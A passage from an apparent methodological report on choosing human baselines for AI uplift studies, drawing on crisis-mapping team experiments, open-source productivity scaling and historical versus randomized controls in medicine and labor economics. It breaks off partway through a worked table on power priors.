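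## Crisis mapping: experimental teams checked against a real deployment

The largest human team in the P&G experiment had two members. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) tested teams of up to 32 people on a crisis-mapping task that volunteers had already done in a real emergency. These scaled-down teams can therefore be compared with the record of the real deployment. Neither group had an AI assistant, so any difference between them is a difference between human baselines.

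The emergency was Typhoon Pablo, which struck the Philippines on December 4, 2012. The next day, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid asked online volunteers to find pictures and videos of the damage on Twitter and work out where each one came from. Volunteers call this work crisis mapping. The Standby Task Force, one of the groups that responded, had been doing it since 2010. Its *How the UN Used Social Media in Response to Typhoon Pablo (Updated)* describes the result as the first official UN crisis map based entirely on social media data, and reports that the Philippine government also used the information.

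### The task and the score

Mao and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them 1,567 of the tweets that the task force had processed. Participants had to find tweets about specific damage (such as a flooded road), record each event with its type and location, and check existing records. They worked in a web application with a shared table, a map and chat rooms. Everyone completed a tutorial first, but nobody told the teams how to organize themselves.

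The experiment took place in August 2014, with 258 people randomly assigned to 47 teams: 18 people working alone, 11 pairs, six teams of four, and four teams each of eight, 16 and 32. Every team had one hour. Participants earned $6 an hour plus up to $9 more, depending on how their team's score compared with the best team's, so a team that scored half as well as the best earned $10.50 an hour. They earned nothing for idle time.

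The score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of a team's reports that match an event in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's events that the team found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. The key had 49 events, so the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2 × matched events ÷ (reports submitted + 49).

A team that submitted 30 reports and matched 21 events would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.53. Two reports of the same event count as one match and one error.

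### More people, less effort each

Scores rose with the number of person-hours a team worked. The rise appeared to slow as teams grew, but the evidence is weak because the curvature was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.15) and a straight line fitted the data almost as well. F1 also can't exceed 1, so the curve would eventually have to flatten even if every additional person worked just as hard.

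People worked less hard in large teams. Mao and colleagues measured effort by counting each person's actions and weighting each one by the average time that type of action took. In the largest teams, effort per person was roughly 30% lower than among people working alone. If output depended only on total effort, a team of 32 would produce 22.4 times as much as one person, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.90. Members of large teams also spent more of their time dismissing irrelevant tweets, which takes one click, and about half as much on classifying events, which takes thought. They did this even though the pay rule discouraged loafing.

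However, members of larger teams collaborated more. The researchers calculated an effective number of contributors per event, which is 1 if one person does all the work and 2 if two people share it equally. This number more than doubled from people working alone to the largest teams. Many participants in the large teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate, but their teams still scored higher than the small ones.

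### Adding up people who worked alone

Mao and colleagues built "synthetic teams" to find out whether working together was worth the lost effort. They drew people at random from the 18 who had worked alone, combined all their reports, and scored the result as if one team had submitted it. This is the same idea as pooling the results of several hacking teams.

The synthetic teams generally beat the real ones at small sizes. They did best at about eight people and then got worse. With 16 or more people, they averaged 0.348, compared with 0.535 for real teams. A baseline built by adding up individuals would therefore be too high for small teams and too low for large ones. For teams of 16 or more, it would inflate an uplift estimate by a factor of 1.54.

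The reversal comes from duplicates and mistakes. Synthetic teams found more of the events than real teams, but nobody removed repeated reports or settled conflicting ones, so precision fell as the teams grew. Suppose 16 people working alone submitted ten reports each and together matched 35 of the 49 events. Their F1 would be 70 ÷ 209, or 0.33. If an editor then merged the 160 reports into 70 without losing any of the 35 events, F1 would rise to 0.59, above the real teams' average. At a minute per report, the editing would take less than three hours.

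Real teams may therefore have won mainly because they could edit their work, and a synthetic team with one editor might have been a much better stand-in for a large organization. Pooled hacking teams wouldn't need an editor, because contest software rejects wrong answers and a second correct answer does no harm. The result for large synthetic teams also depends on only 18 individuals. Any team of 16 includes nearly all of them, so one careless participant would affect almost every draw.

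### Twelve hours against one

The largest experimental teams scored about as well as the Standby Task Force. The Task Force's deployment lasted about 12 hours. Thirty-two volunteers registered for it, but only 18 user names appear in the resulting list of tweets. That gives 216 to 384 person-hours, compared with at most 32 for an experimental team. The volunteers seem to have needed 7 to 12 times as much labor.

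Patrick Meier, a co-founder of the task force, disputes the comparison. In *How Can Digital Humanitarians Best Organize for Disaster Response?* (2016), a post on the blog iRevolutions, Meier explains that most of the 12 hours went to contacting the makers of a crowdsourcing platform, adapting it to the task and testing it. The volunteers also had trouble with an early version of the software that collected the tweets, whereas the experimental teams received the tweets ready to use. Mao replied that an appendix to the paper listed the differences, and Meier answered that they belonged in the main text.

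Meier has the stronger argument here, because the paper describes the volunteers as participating "continually for twelve hours". If they spent most of that time on software, the 18 named volunteers spent less than six hours each on mapping, or under 108 person-hours in total. Some may have slept, since the deployment ran overnight in Europe. The experiment's software subtracted inactive time, but no published log subtracts it for the volunteers. Some of the 14 people whose names don't appear may have checked other people's work, and some may have done nothing.

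The volunteer headcount also omits some labor. According to iRevolutions' *Summary* (2012), written on the day the volunteers delivered their data, workers on another crowdsourcing site checked whether links led to pictures or videos, and a research institute in Qatar ran algorithms to remove retweets and tweets without links. The experiment's headcount likewise leaves out the researchers who wrote more than 30,000 lines of code for the application and the experimental system.

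Whether to count such preparation depends on what the baseline represents. An organization that receives an unfamiliar request has to find and adapt its tools, and AI might shorten that work, so a study of unfamiliar requests should count it, while a study of routine requests should leave it out. In either case, the same rule should apply to the organization and the AI-assisted team.

The table shows how much this matters. It supposes that two people with AI could produce an equally good map in one hour.

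| Human baseline | People | Hours each | Person-hours | Ratio to two AI-assisted person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest experimental team | 32 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| Named volunteers, if a quarter of the time went on mapping | 18 | 3 | 54 | 27 |
| Named volunteers, if half did | 18 | 6 | 108 | 54 |
| Named volunteers, whole deployment | 18 | 12 | 216 | 108 |
| All registered volunteers, whole deployment | 32 | 12 | 384 | 192 |

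A researcher could defend either the first row or the fourth as the human baseline, yet they differ almost sevenfold before any AI is involved. The numbers of people are much closer (18 to 32 volunteers and 32 participants), so nearly all of the gap comes from the hours, and comparing headcounts alone would miss it.

### Who wrote the answer key

The similar scores are weaker evidence of equal quality than they seem, because the answer key included only events that an experimental team had reported. The researchers combined all of those events, merged duplicates, and deleted any events they couldn't verify from the linked content or the volunteers' map. An event that only the volunteers found was therefore left out of the key and would count as an error in their score.

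*Experimental Studies of Human Behavior in Social Computing Systems* (Mao, 2015), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, discusses one cause of such errors. Some links had died between 2012 and 2014, so the experimental teams could not have seen everything the volunteers saw. Mao checked the volunteers' data and found that the dead links had rarely mattered.

The format of the volunteers' work was probably a bigger problem. Their spreadsheet had a row for each tweet because the UN had asked for tweets. The researchers scored 87 rows, which described far fewer than 87 events. They removed obvious duplicates, but apparently not every pair of tweets about the same damage. If the 87 rows matched 35 events, the volunteers' F1 would be 0.51. Merging the rows into 45 reports would raise it to 0.74 without any additional mapping. The volunteers had also tried to exclude links to news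 articles, while the experimental teams could use an article as evidence of damage. Both differences would make the volunteers look worse than they were.

The rule for matching a report to an event was fairly lenient. According to Mao, a report counted if its type, province and region were correct, or if two of the three were correct and its coordinates were within about 20 kilometers of the event. This seems reasonable for a regional map, but it would not distinguish a team that located the right village from one that chose a neighboring village. Mao calls the comparison with the volunteers "approximate, not exact", but still considers it persuasive evidence that the experiment resembles real crisis mapping.

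Reusing this key to test AI would penalize a team for finding real events that the key lacks. Suppose an AI-assisted team found all 49 events in the key and another 11 real ones that every human team had missed. Its F1 would be 98 ÷ 109, or 0.90, while a team that found only the 49 would score 1. Graders would need to verify the new events, add them to the key and rescore every team, including the original human teams.

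### When a group is worth more than its members

In crisis mapping, people can gain from working together because they can correct one another's reports, but other tasks may not offer such a gain. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) compared 196 groups of three with 234 people working alone on one task at five levels of complexity. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student valued some rooms more than others, and rules kept certain students apart or together.

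They matched each group with a "nominal group", three people who had worked separately, and used one member's result as the benchmark. The groups found better solutions than a randomly chosen member, but slightly worse ones than the member with the best earlier scores. On the most complex problems, the groups were as fast as the fastest member and scored more per minute than the most efficient one. They had no such advantage on simple problems. These comparisons use elapsed time, so a group of three that finishes as quickly as one person has used three times as much labor.

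A newer study of the same task seems to contradict this result. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) had 85 participants, mostly students, work alone or in groups of three on video calls. Groups scored 100% of the maximum on easy problems and 90% on hard ones, while individuals scored 94% on both. The difference between groups and individuals on hard problems narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

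This is weak evidence of a reversal. Each group condition had only seven groups of three people. Each group shared one answer, but the analysis appears to treat all 21 people as independent observations. The hard problems were also much easier than the hardest ones in the earlier study, with eight students and eight rules instead of 18 of each. Nederhand and colleagues suggest that video calls may make coordination harder than text chat does, but a direct test would have to vary the means of communication within one experiment.

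The drawbacks of working together can also outweigh the benefits on real tasks. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020), Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri asked people to classify photographs of wildlife from a national park in Mozambique. Pairs were slower than individuals, even when both members had trained on similar animals. Pairing helped only with identifying species, the hardest part of the task, where people without the relevant training were more accurate with a trained partner. As at P&G, the benefit came from having someone who knew the subject.

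Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *The Task Space*. They gave 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, to 1,231 people who worked alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. With an almost fivefold range, a researcher who measured the benefit of teamwork on one task and applied it to another could be badly wrong, even for teams of the same size.

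Hu and colleagues also found a way to reduce this error. They described each task by 24 characteristics, such as whether it involves planning, and used these to predict how well groups would perform on tasks they had not used to fit the model. The predictions were significantly better than those based on traditional task categories. A researcher who needs a baseline for a planning staff could use the same characteristics to choose an experimental task that resembles the staff's work, rather than one that simply has existing data on large teams.

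## From small teams to large ones: the dispute over open-source productivity

The largest team in the crisis-mapping experiment had 32 members. To turn results like these into a baseline for an organization of 2,000, a researcher has to extrapolate far beyond that size, usually with a power law: output = k × (team size)^b.

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line: log(output) = log(k) + b × log(team size). The researcher plots each team's output against its size on logarithmic axes and fits a line, whose slope is the scaling exponent b. If teams of 10 produce 100 reports each and teams of 20 produce 174 each, the slope is log(1.74) ÷ log(2), or 0.80.

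Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose a pilot study compares teams of five and ten and overstates the ratio of the larger team's output to the smaller team's by 10%. Going from five people to 2,000 takes 8.6 doublings, and the error compounds with each one, so the estimate for 2,000 people is 2.3 times the true value.

Open-source software seems well suited to measuring b because projects range from one developer to thousands, and their public records show who changed what and when. Two research groups at ETH Zürich used such records but reached opposite conclusions.

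### Two groups, two definitions of a team

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in each window with the number of developers who had made at least one. Commits grew in proportion to the number of active developers raised to a power that averaged about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied commits by about 2.5.

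They proposed two explanations. One commit can prompt another, as when a developer fixes a bug in someone else's change. A larger group is also more likely to include an exceptionally productive person. If the share of people who contribute more than r falls as r^(−μ), with μ below 1, total output grows as (group size)^(1/μ). For the Apache web server, μ was about 0.92, which gives an exponent of 1.09, but the measured exponent was 1.5. Exceptional individuals alone would therefore explain only a small part of the effect in that project. They also couldn't sustain the effect in a staff of thousands, because one person can do only so much in a week.

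Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015) disagreed in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*. Maximilien Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pulled less hard as the group grew. The study covered 58 of the 100 projects most often copied by users of the code-hosting site GitHub, each with at least 50 developers over its history.

Scholtes and colleagues objected to counting commits because developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts. They preferred to count the characters that developers inserted, deleted or replaced each week. They also defined a team much more broadly, as everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days, because a developer who had been inactive for longer had less than a 10% chance of returning.

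By this definition, larger teams were less productive. As team size grew, commits per active developer fell with an exponent of −0.24 and characters changed per active developer with an exponent of −0.36. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, their reply to the criticism, Maillart and Sornette (2019) compare these figures with their own exponent of 4/3. The −0.24 figure does not by itself show that total output grows with an exponent of 0.76, the result of adding 1.

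That sum mixes two definitions of size. The −0.24 comes from relating output per person active in one week to the number of people active in 295 days. When Scholtes and colleagues related total output to team size, they found exponents of only 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for characters.

Most of the difference comes from how many team members were active each week. Total commits equal the number of active developers times the commits each one makes, so the exponents add up, and the number of active developers must have grown roughly as team size to the power 0.49. When a team quadrupled, only about twice as many people did any work in a given week, which accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall from an exponent of 1. Volunteers can come and go like this, but most of a ministry's 2,000 employees are at work in any given week, so an exponent of 0.25 would badly underestimate what they produce.

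Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, avoided the mismatch by counting people and output over the same 42 weeks. They sampled 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, across ten size bands so that small projects would not dominate. Output per person fell as teams grew on all eight of their measures, with exponents from −0.20 to −0.34, which gives exponents of 0.66 to 0.80 for total output.

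An exponent of 0.76 is therefore plausible, though the −0.24 doesn't establish it. The exponent may be too low for paid staff, because someone who made one small change in 42 weeks counts as a full member of the team.

### From five people to 2,000

An organization of 2,000 has 400 times as many people as a team of five. The table shows how much more it would produce under each exponent.

| Exponent | Basis | Output of 2,000 people, relative to five |
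|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | Sornette and colleagues | 2,950 |
| 1 | Output proportional to size | 400 |
| 0.80 | Gote and colleagues, highest | 121 |
| 0.76 | Within Gote and colleagues' range | 95 |
| 0.66 | Gote and colleagues, lowest | 52 |
| 0.25 | Scholtes and colleagues, commits | 4.5 |
| 0.14 | Scholtes and colleagues, characters | 2.3 |

The baseline for an unassisted organization of 2,000, scaled up from a team of five, is 31 times higher with an exponent of 4/3 than with 0.76. Suppose five people with AI produce 300 times as much as five people without it. With an exponent of 0.76, they produce about three times as much as the organization, and matching them would take about 9,100 unassisted people. With 4/3, they produce only a tenth as much as the organization, and 360 unassisted people could match them.

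Neither group offered its exponent for this purpose. Sornette and colleagues thought the gains were limited to projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers, and said their data were too scattered for a firm conclusion about larger ones. Scholtes and colleagues warned against using their fitted lines to predict output. In their data, team size explained only 16% of the variation in commits per active developer and 8% in characters.

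### What the replication found

Both sides suggested that the choice of projects might explain the conflict. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, and only three projects appeared in both studies. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each method to the other group's projects. Each method mostly reproduced its original result, which should have changed if the projects were responsible. Sornette's method gave an exponent above 1 for 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method gave an exponent below 1 for 130 of the 159 projects from Sornette's sample that it could analyze.

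Gut and Goldman then found a fault in each method. Sornette's method estimated a slope for every 250-day period but kept only the slopes that differed from zero at p < 0.01. Shallow slopes are harder to distinguish from zero, so this filter discarded many of the low values. Without it, the average exponent fell by about 15%. A reduction of that size would lower 4/3 to about 1.14 and the 2,950 in the table to about 900.

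The fault in Scholtes's method probably comes from work done before a project joined GitHub. If three developers upload two years of code in their first week, they appear in the records as a tiny team with very high output. The larger teams that come later look unproductive by comparison, so productivity appears to fall as team size rises. Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days of each project to avoid this.

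| Method | Projects | Exponent above 1, original method | Exponent above 1, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette | Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 134 of 148 |
| Sornette | Scholtes's | 55 of 58 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes | Sornette's | 29 of 159 | 65 of 150 |
| Scholtes | Scholtes's | 0 of 58 | 11 of 57 |

In the original studies, the share of projects with an exponent above 1 differed by 99 percentage points. With both methods corrected and applied to all the projects, the gap was still 49 points (about 85% against 37%). The different definitions of a team probably explain much of the remaining gap, but Gut and Goldman left the length of the time windows for future work. Their comparison also considers only whether each project's exponent is above or below 1, so two methods that gave 0.98 and 1.02 for the same project would count as disagreeing, although choosing one over the other would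 hardly affect a baseline.

The software that extracts data from project records can also affect a study's conclusions. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three studies of software projects with four extraction tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held up across the tools, but the conclusion of the third did not.

### Gains that fade as teams grow

Small teams can have a different exponent from large ones. Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, examined GitHub groups of up to 20 people during each project's first three months. Output per person, measured in code uploads, rose with group size with an exponent of 0.28, so the exponent for total output was 1.28. In groups of one to six, each additional member was associated with about 4.4 more uploads per person. In groups of 15 to 20, the gain was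 only about 0.8. The gain never became negative, but the study excluded larger groups because they were too rare to analyze reliably.

A pilot confined to small groups could therefore give a badly wrong baseline for large organizations. With an exponent of 1.28, 2,000 people would produce about 2,140 times as much as five people. If the exponent were 1.28 up to 20 people and 0.76 beyond that, they would produce only 195 times as much. Extrapolating from the pilot would then set the baseline 11 times too high and make the uplift from AI look 11 times too small.

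Even the gain in small groups may not carry over to paid employees. Murić and colleagues found that the same people contributed more to projects with more collaborators, so the gain wasn't only because larger groups attracted busier developers. But a volunteer who spends an evening on a popular project instead of a solitary one raises the popular project's output without necessarily producing more overall. Employees who already work full time on one task have no other project from which to shift effort.

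Gote and colleagues found weaker signs of a turning point. On two of their eight measures, output per person peaked at a team size of 7 or 19 and then declined. The peak disappeared once they adjusted for how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of each developer's editing was on other people's code. The adjustment may help explain why productivity changes with size, but a forecaster should leave it out, since an organization can't grow from five people to 2,000 and keep its working relationships the same. Gote and colleagues also warn that a sample dominated by small projects can produce a positive slope even when the overall relationship is negative.

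The best-known argument for such a decline is Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who stated it in 1975, argued that new members need time to become useful and that more people means more communication. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so the number of pairs rises from 10 in a team of five to 1,999,000 in a team of 2,000.

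The first reason applies to a team that is growing, so it is barely relevant to a headquarters that has had 2,000 members for years. Organizations reduce the second problem by dividing into departments. If 2,000 people work in 200 groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk to other groups, 28,900 pairs of people have to communicate instead of nearly two million. A pilot team of five doesn't need such a structure, so it can't show how well one works.

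### When the curve itself is wrong

Output might not follow a power law. In *Faster alone vs. further together*, Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,537,284 research papers responding to 25 crises, including Hurricane Katrina and the COVID-19 pandemic. They measured each paper's impact by its mentions in other research papers, news stories and policy documents. Impact grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of authors, so each doubling of that number added a similar amount of impact instead of multiplying the total. A logarithmic curve fitted the data better than a straight line or a quadratic curve, though the rate of growth varied between crises.

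Logarithmic and power-law growth are hard to tell apart in small teams. Papers by one author averaged 6.1 mentions in other research, papers by two to four authors 15.1, and papers by five to nine authors 25.0. If we take three and seven as typical sizes for the last two groups, a logarithmic curve and a power law can both pass through the first and last averages. For three authors, the logarithmic curve predicts 16.7 mentions and the power law 13.5, each 1.6 away from the actual average. For 2,000 authors, the logarithmic curve predicts about 80 mentions and the power law about 1,500.

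Citations are an imperfect measure of what a team achieves, and Coles and colleagues don't claim that adding authors caused the increase. Promising ideas may attract more collaborators, and large teams may have more contacts who cite their work. Solo authors published about 100 days sooner than teams, which matters if the baseline is for an emergency.

### A defensible extrapolation

A pilot should test several team sizes, including some well above 20, to see whether the slope changes. A wider range also reduces the effect of measurement error. In the earlier example, a 10% error between teams of five and ten grew to a factor of 2.3 when extrapolated to 2,000 people. The same error between teams of five and 80 would make the estimate only 23% too high.

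Researchers should also check the curve against at least one large organization, using the same task, scoring and rule for who counts as a member. The check doesn't have to be very precise. 500 people would produce 464 times as much as five under an exponent of 4/3 and 33 times as much under 0.76, so even a measurement that was wrong by a factor of two could tell these apart. It would also give researchers a closer starting point for estimating the output of larger organizations. Estimates for 2,000 people under the two exponents differ by a factor of 31 when they start from five people, but only 2.2 when they start from 500.

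Without such a check, a study should report its result for a range of exponents. The crisis-mapping effort data suggest about 0.90 and COCOMO II implies 0.91, but the exponent differs for other kinds of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, lists human exponents of about 0.65 for Ringelmann's experiments, 0.77 for listed firms and 1.3 for a study that measured size by number of employees. If a researcher can't rule out values on either side of 1, the reported range for 2,000 people should include values above and below 400 times the output of five.

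## Historical comparison groups checked against randomized ones

Nobody can see the error in a baseline taken from old records unless someone also runs a concurrent comparison. Hardly anyone has done this for large organizations, but doctors and economists have done it for patients and job seekers. Their results show how large the error can be and whether it tends to be too high or too low.

Researchers usually test a new medical treatment with a randomized trial, assigning patients by chance to the treatment or to a control group, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. A cheaper method is to treat every new patient and use the hospital's earlier patients as historical controls. Labor economists face a similar choice when a government wants to know whether a training program raised people's earnings. They can assign places by lottery or compare the trainees with people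 from a national survey. Where researchers have used both methods, they can use the randomized result to measure how far off the cheaper one was.

### Six therapies tested both ways

In *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials*, Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) searched the medical literature for therapies that doctors had tested with both randomized and historical controls. They found six, including coronary artery surgery and anticoagulants after a heart attack. The new therapy came out better in 44 of the 56 trials with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomized trials (20%).

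Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial, but historical control patients generally did worse than randomized ones, which produced the gap. In the terms used for AI, the assumed baseline was too low, so the estimated uplift was too high. Where the data allowed it, adjusting for known differences in the patients' prognoses barely changed the results. Sacks and colleagues suspected that patient selection caused the difference. A surgeon trying a new operation may choose people likely to survive it, while the old records also include people too ill for surgery.

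If only 20% of the historical trials should have favored the therapy, about 33 of the 44 that did were wrong. The real number is probably lower, since Sacks and colleagues also thought randomized trials were often too small to detect a useful benefit.

Historical comparisons can go wrong even when the patients seem alike. Testing Treatments (2015), a guide to medical research for the public, describes a comparison of patients who received the same treatments at different times. The differences in death rates ranged from 24% lower to 46% higher, although the patients were not detectably different. A drug with no effect, tested against such records, could seem to prevent about a quarter of deaths or to increase them by almost half. Unrecorded improvements in nursing or infection control may explain some of the changes.

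Planners of a randomized trial have to predict how the control group will do in order to decide how many patients they need. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, a study of childhood cancer, compared these predictions with what happened and concluded that historically controlled studies are biased in favor of the new treatment. Researchers studying AI could do the same cheaply by using old records to predict what an unassisted team will produce, writing the prediction down, and then running a few unassisted teams to check it.

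### A job program with a known answer

The best-known test in economics used the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American program of the mid-1970s that offered 9 to 18 months of paid work to women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The operators randomly assigned qualified applicants to a job or to a control group that received no help. The randomized estimates were that the program raised annual earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women, in 1982 dollars. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. If the methods economists used at the time worked, they should have recovered the randomized estimates from this data.

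The survey-based estimates for men ranged from −$15,578 to +$1,714. The lowest came from a simple comparison of the trainees with ordinary male household heads, which economists would not have trusted. But even the 18 estimates that accounted for earlier earnings ranged from −$2,380 to +$1,466, and 14 were negative.

The table shows the same problem in terms of uplift, calculated by dividing the trainees' average earnings after the program by those of each comparison group, without adjustment.

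| Comparison group | Average earnings after the program | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Women, randomized controls | $3,819 | 1.22 |
| Women, household heads | $8,016 | 0.58 |
| Women, household heads on welfare and not working | $1,602 | 2.92 |
| Men, randomized controls | $5,090 | 1.17 |
| Men, household heads | $21,542 | 0.28 |
| Men, household heads not working when surveyed | $5,279 | 1.13 |

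The figure of 2.92 is the most worrying because its comparison group seemed well matched to the trainees. These 118 women had earned an average of $937 in 1975, close to the trainees' $895, and had similar schooling. The comparison passed the same statistical tests as the randomized one, yet its estimate was about $2,100 too high. By 1979 the randomized controls were earning more than four times as much as in 1975 without the program's help, while the survey group's earnings had risen by only 71%. The women who applied to the program were several years younger on average and perhaps more eager to find work. A researcher who matches two agencies on last year's caseload runs the same risk if only one of them volunteered for an AI pilot.

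With the group of men without work, by contrast, adjustment made the estimate worse. The simple difference in earnings was $697, not far from the true $886, but adjusting for age, schooling and race changed it to −$509. Both estimates are imprecise, so the change may be due to chance, but a researcher still can't assume that each extra adjustment brings the estimate closer to the truth.

Comparing earnings growth instead of earnings levels also failed for the women, giving estimates of $2,126 to $3,578. The trainees' earnings had fallen before they joined, in some cases because of temporary bad luck, so their earnings would probably have risen again without the training. Similarly, a company that buys AI tools after its worst quarter would tend to look more productive a year later, even if the tools did nothing.

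### What better statistics repaired

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalyzed the program's data with methods developed since 1986. The main improvement concerns overlap, which means that the comparison group includes people similar to each trainee. Researchers now estimate each person's probability of being in the program, called the propensity score, from characteristics such as age, schooling and earlier earnings. They then drop anyone without a counterpart in the other group who has a similar score.

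Imbens and Xu found that the choice of statistical method mattered much less after this trimming. With one of the surveys, the estimates for men centered on the randomized benchmark, which was $1,911 for the subset they used. With the other survey, the methods also agreed fairly well, but every estimate was negative while the benchmark was +$306. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. Still, agreement among methods is poor evidence that any of them is right, because they can all share the same bad comparison group.

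None of the methods can correct for differences that nobody measured, such as perseverance. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) similarly argues that using historical controls in medicine almost assumes that researchers already know everything that determines how patients respond.

Imbens and Xu looked for such hidden differences with a placebo test, which estimates the program's effect on something it could not have affected, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training. The randomized comparison correctly gave an effect close to zero. Every survey-based method gave a large negative effect, even after trimming. This was true even for the survey that had reproduced the benchmark so well, so its success may have been partly luck. A study of Massachusetts lottery players did pass its placebo tests. It had six years of earlier earnings for each player,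 which probably captured much of what made the players different.

A researcher could run a placebo test on an organizational record too, by using it to estimate the "uplift" of a present-day team without AI. The estimate should be 1. If the team appears to be 1.6 times as productive as the record predicts, then newer networks, better staff or an easier task probably account for a good part of any AI-assisted team's advantage over the record.

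### Pocock's conditions applied to an organization

The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for acceptable historical controls in *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (1976). He meant them for adding earlier patients to a randomized control group, which is less ambitious than replacing the group. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) applied Pocock's conditions to electronic health records. These records are a good model for organizational records because hospitals create them for care and billing rather than for research.

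| Pocock's condition | Equivalent for an organization | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| The same, precisely defined standard treatment | The same tools and procedures, without AI | Fails for old records |
| A recent study with the same entry requirements | A recent task, chosen by the same rules | Usually fails |
| The same method of evaluation | The same scoring of the output | Fails unless the old output survives |
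| Similar patient characteristics | Similar staff and equally difficult tasks | Partly checkable |
| The same institution and largely the same investigators | The same organization and graders | Possible within one organization |
| No other reason to expect different results | No other change in technology, budget or urgency | Almost always fails |

A difference in evaluation methods is the easiest of these failures to fix if the old output survives, because graders can score it alongside new work. They could do this with P&G's old proposals, but it would be harder with the 2003 targeting staff, who left mostly counts.

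Harton and colleagues say that health records fail the fifth condition by definition. Organizations can do better on it because a ministry, for example, can compare itself with its own past, just as the study of DC Weekly compared that propaganda site with its own past.

The first two conditions conflict when the treatment is AI, as they do with software records, because recent records include AI users and older ones reflect older technology. Pocock's patients did not present this problem, because people in an earlier trial could not have taken a drug that did not yet exist.

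Even in medicine, historical data only occasionally meet Pocock's conditions exactly, as Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) note in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*. They suggest asking how outcomes, patients and care differed, then choosing a response, from discarding the old data to pooling them fully. Full pooling is suitable only when the old and new controls come from essentially the same study, which would rule it out for almost any large organization.

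### When regulators accept an outside comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes approves a drug with no concurrent control group. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) reports 45 such cases between 2000 and 2019, outside cancer and a few other fields, in which the agency accepted outside or historical data as a control. Most were for rare diseases. The trials of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, treated 15 and 21 infants and compared them with existing records of how the untreated disease develops. In a third of the 45 cases, the comparison was with the patients' own condition before treatment.

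The FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), was still a draft in March 2026. It covers trials that compare treated participants with people outside the trial. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms*, the FDA wants companies to choose the outside group and the method of analysis before the trial begins. They should also consider beforehand whether the design could distinguish the drug's effect from other influences on the outcome.

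With LaLonde's data, someone who chose a comparison group after seeing the results could have reported that the program lowered men's annual earnings by thousands of dollars or raised them by more than a thousand. A study of an AI-assisted team should therefore name the historical organization, the period and the rule for counting staff before the team starts work.

The 2023 draft does not cover using outside data to supplement a randomized control group. The FDA's January 2026 draft on Bayesian statistics addresses the use of earlier data. Companies have to justify how they use such data and show that doing so will not bias the results, according to HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

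### Combining a small current group with old records

A researcher who can afford a few unassisted teams doesn't have to choose between them and the archive. The power prior, a method from Bayesian statistics, uses both but gives the old data less weight. Its central ingredient is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of an unknown quantity explains the data. If θ is the average output of an unassisted team, the formula is

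belief about θ after seeing the data ∝ L(θ | new data) × L(θ | old data)^α × π(θ),

where L is the likelihood, π(θ) is the belief before seeing any data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the old data disappear from the formula, and at 1 they count as much as the new data.

The arithmetic is simple if output varies equally among old and new teams and the researcher starts with no strong belief. Each old team then counts as a fraction α of a new one:

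baseline = (n × new average + α × m × old average) ÷ (n + α × m),

where n is the number of new teams and m the number of old ones.

Suppose four unassisted teams of analysts average 50 usable assessments a week, while 36 earlier teams of the same size averaged 35, according to records. The standard deviation among teams is 10 in both groups, and AI-assisted teams average 100.

| Weight α | New teams that the 36 old ones count as | Estimated baseline | Standard error of the baseline | Estimated uplift |
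|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 2.33 |
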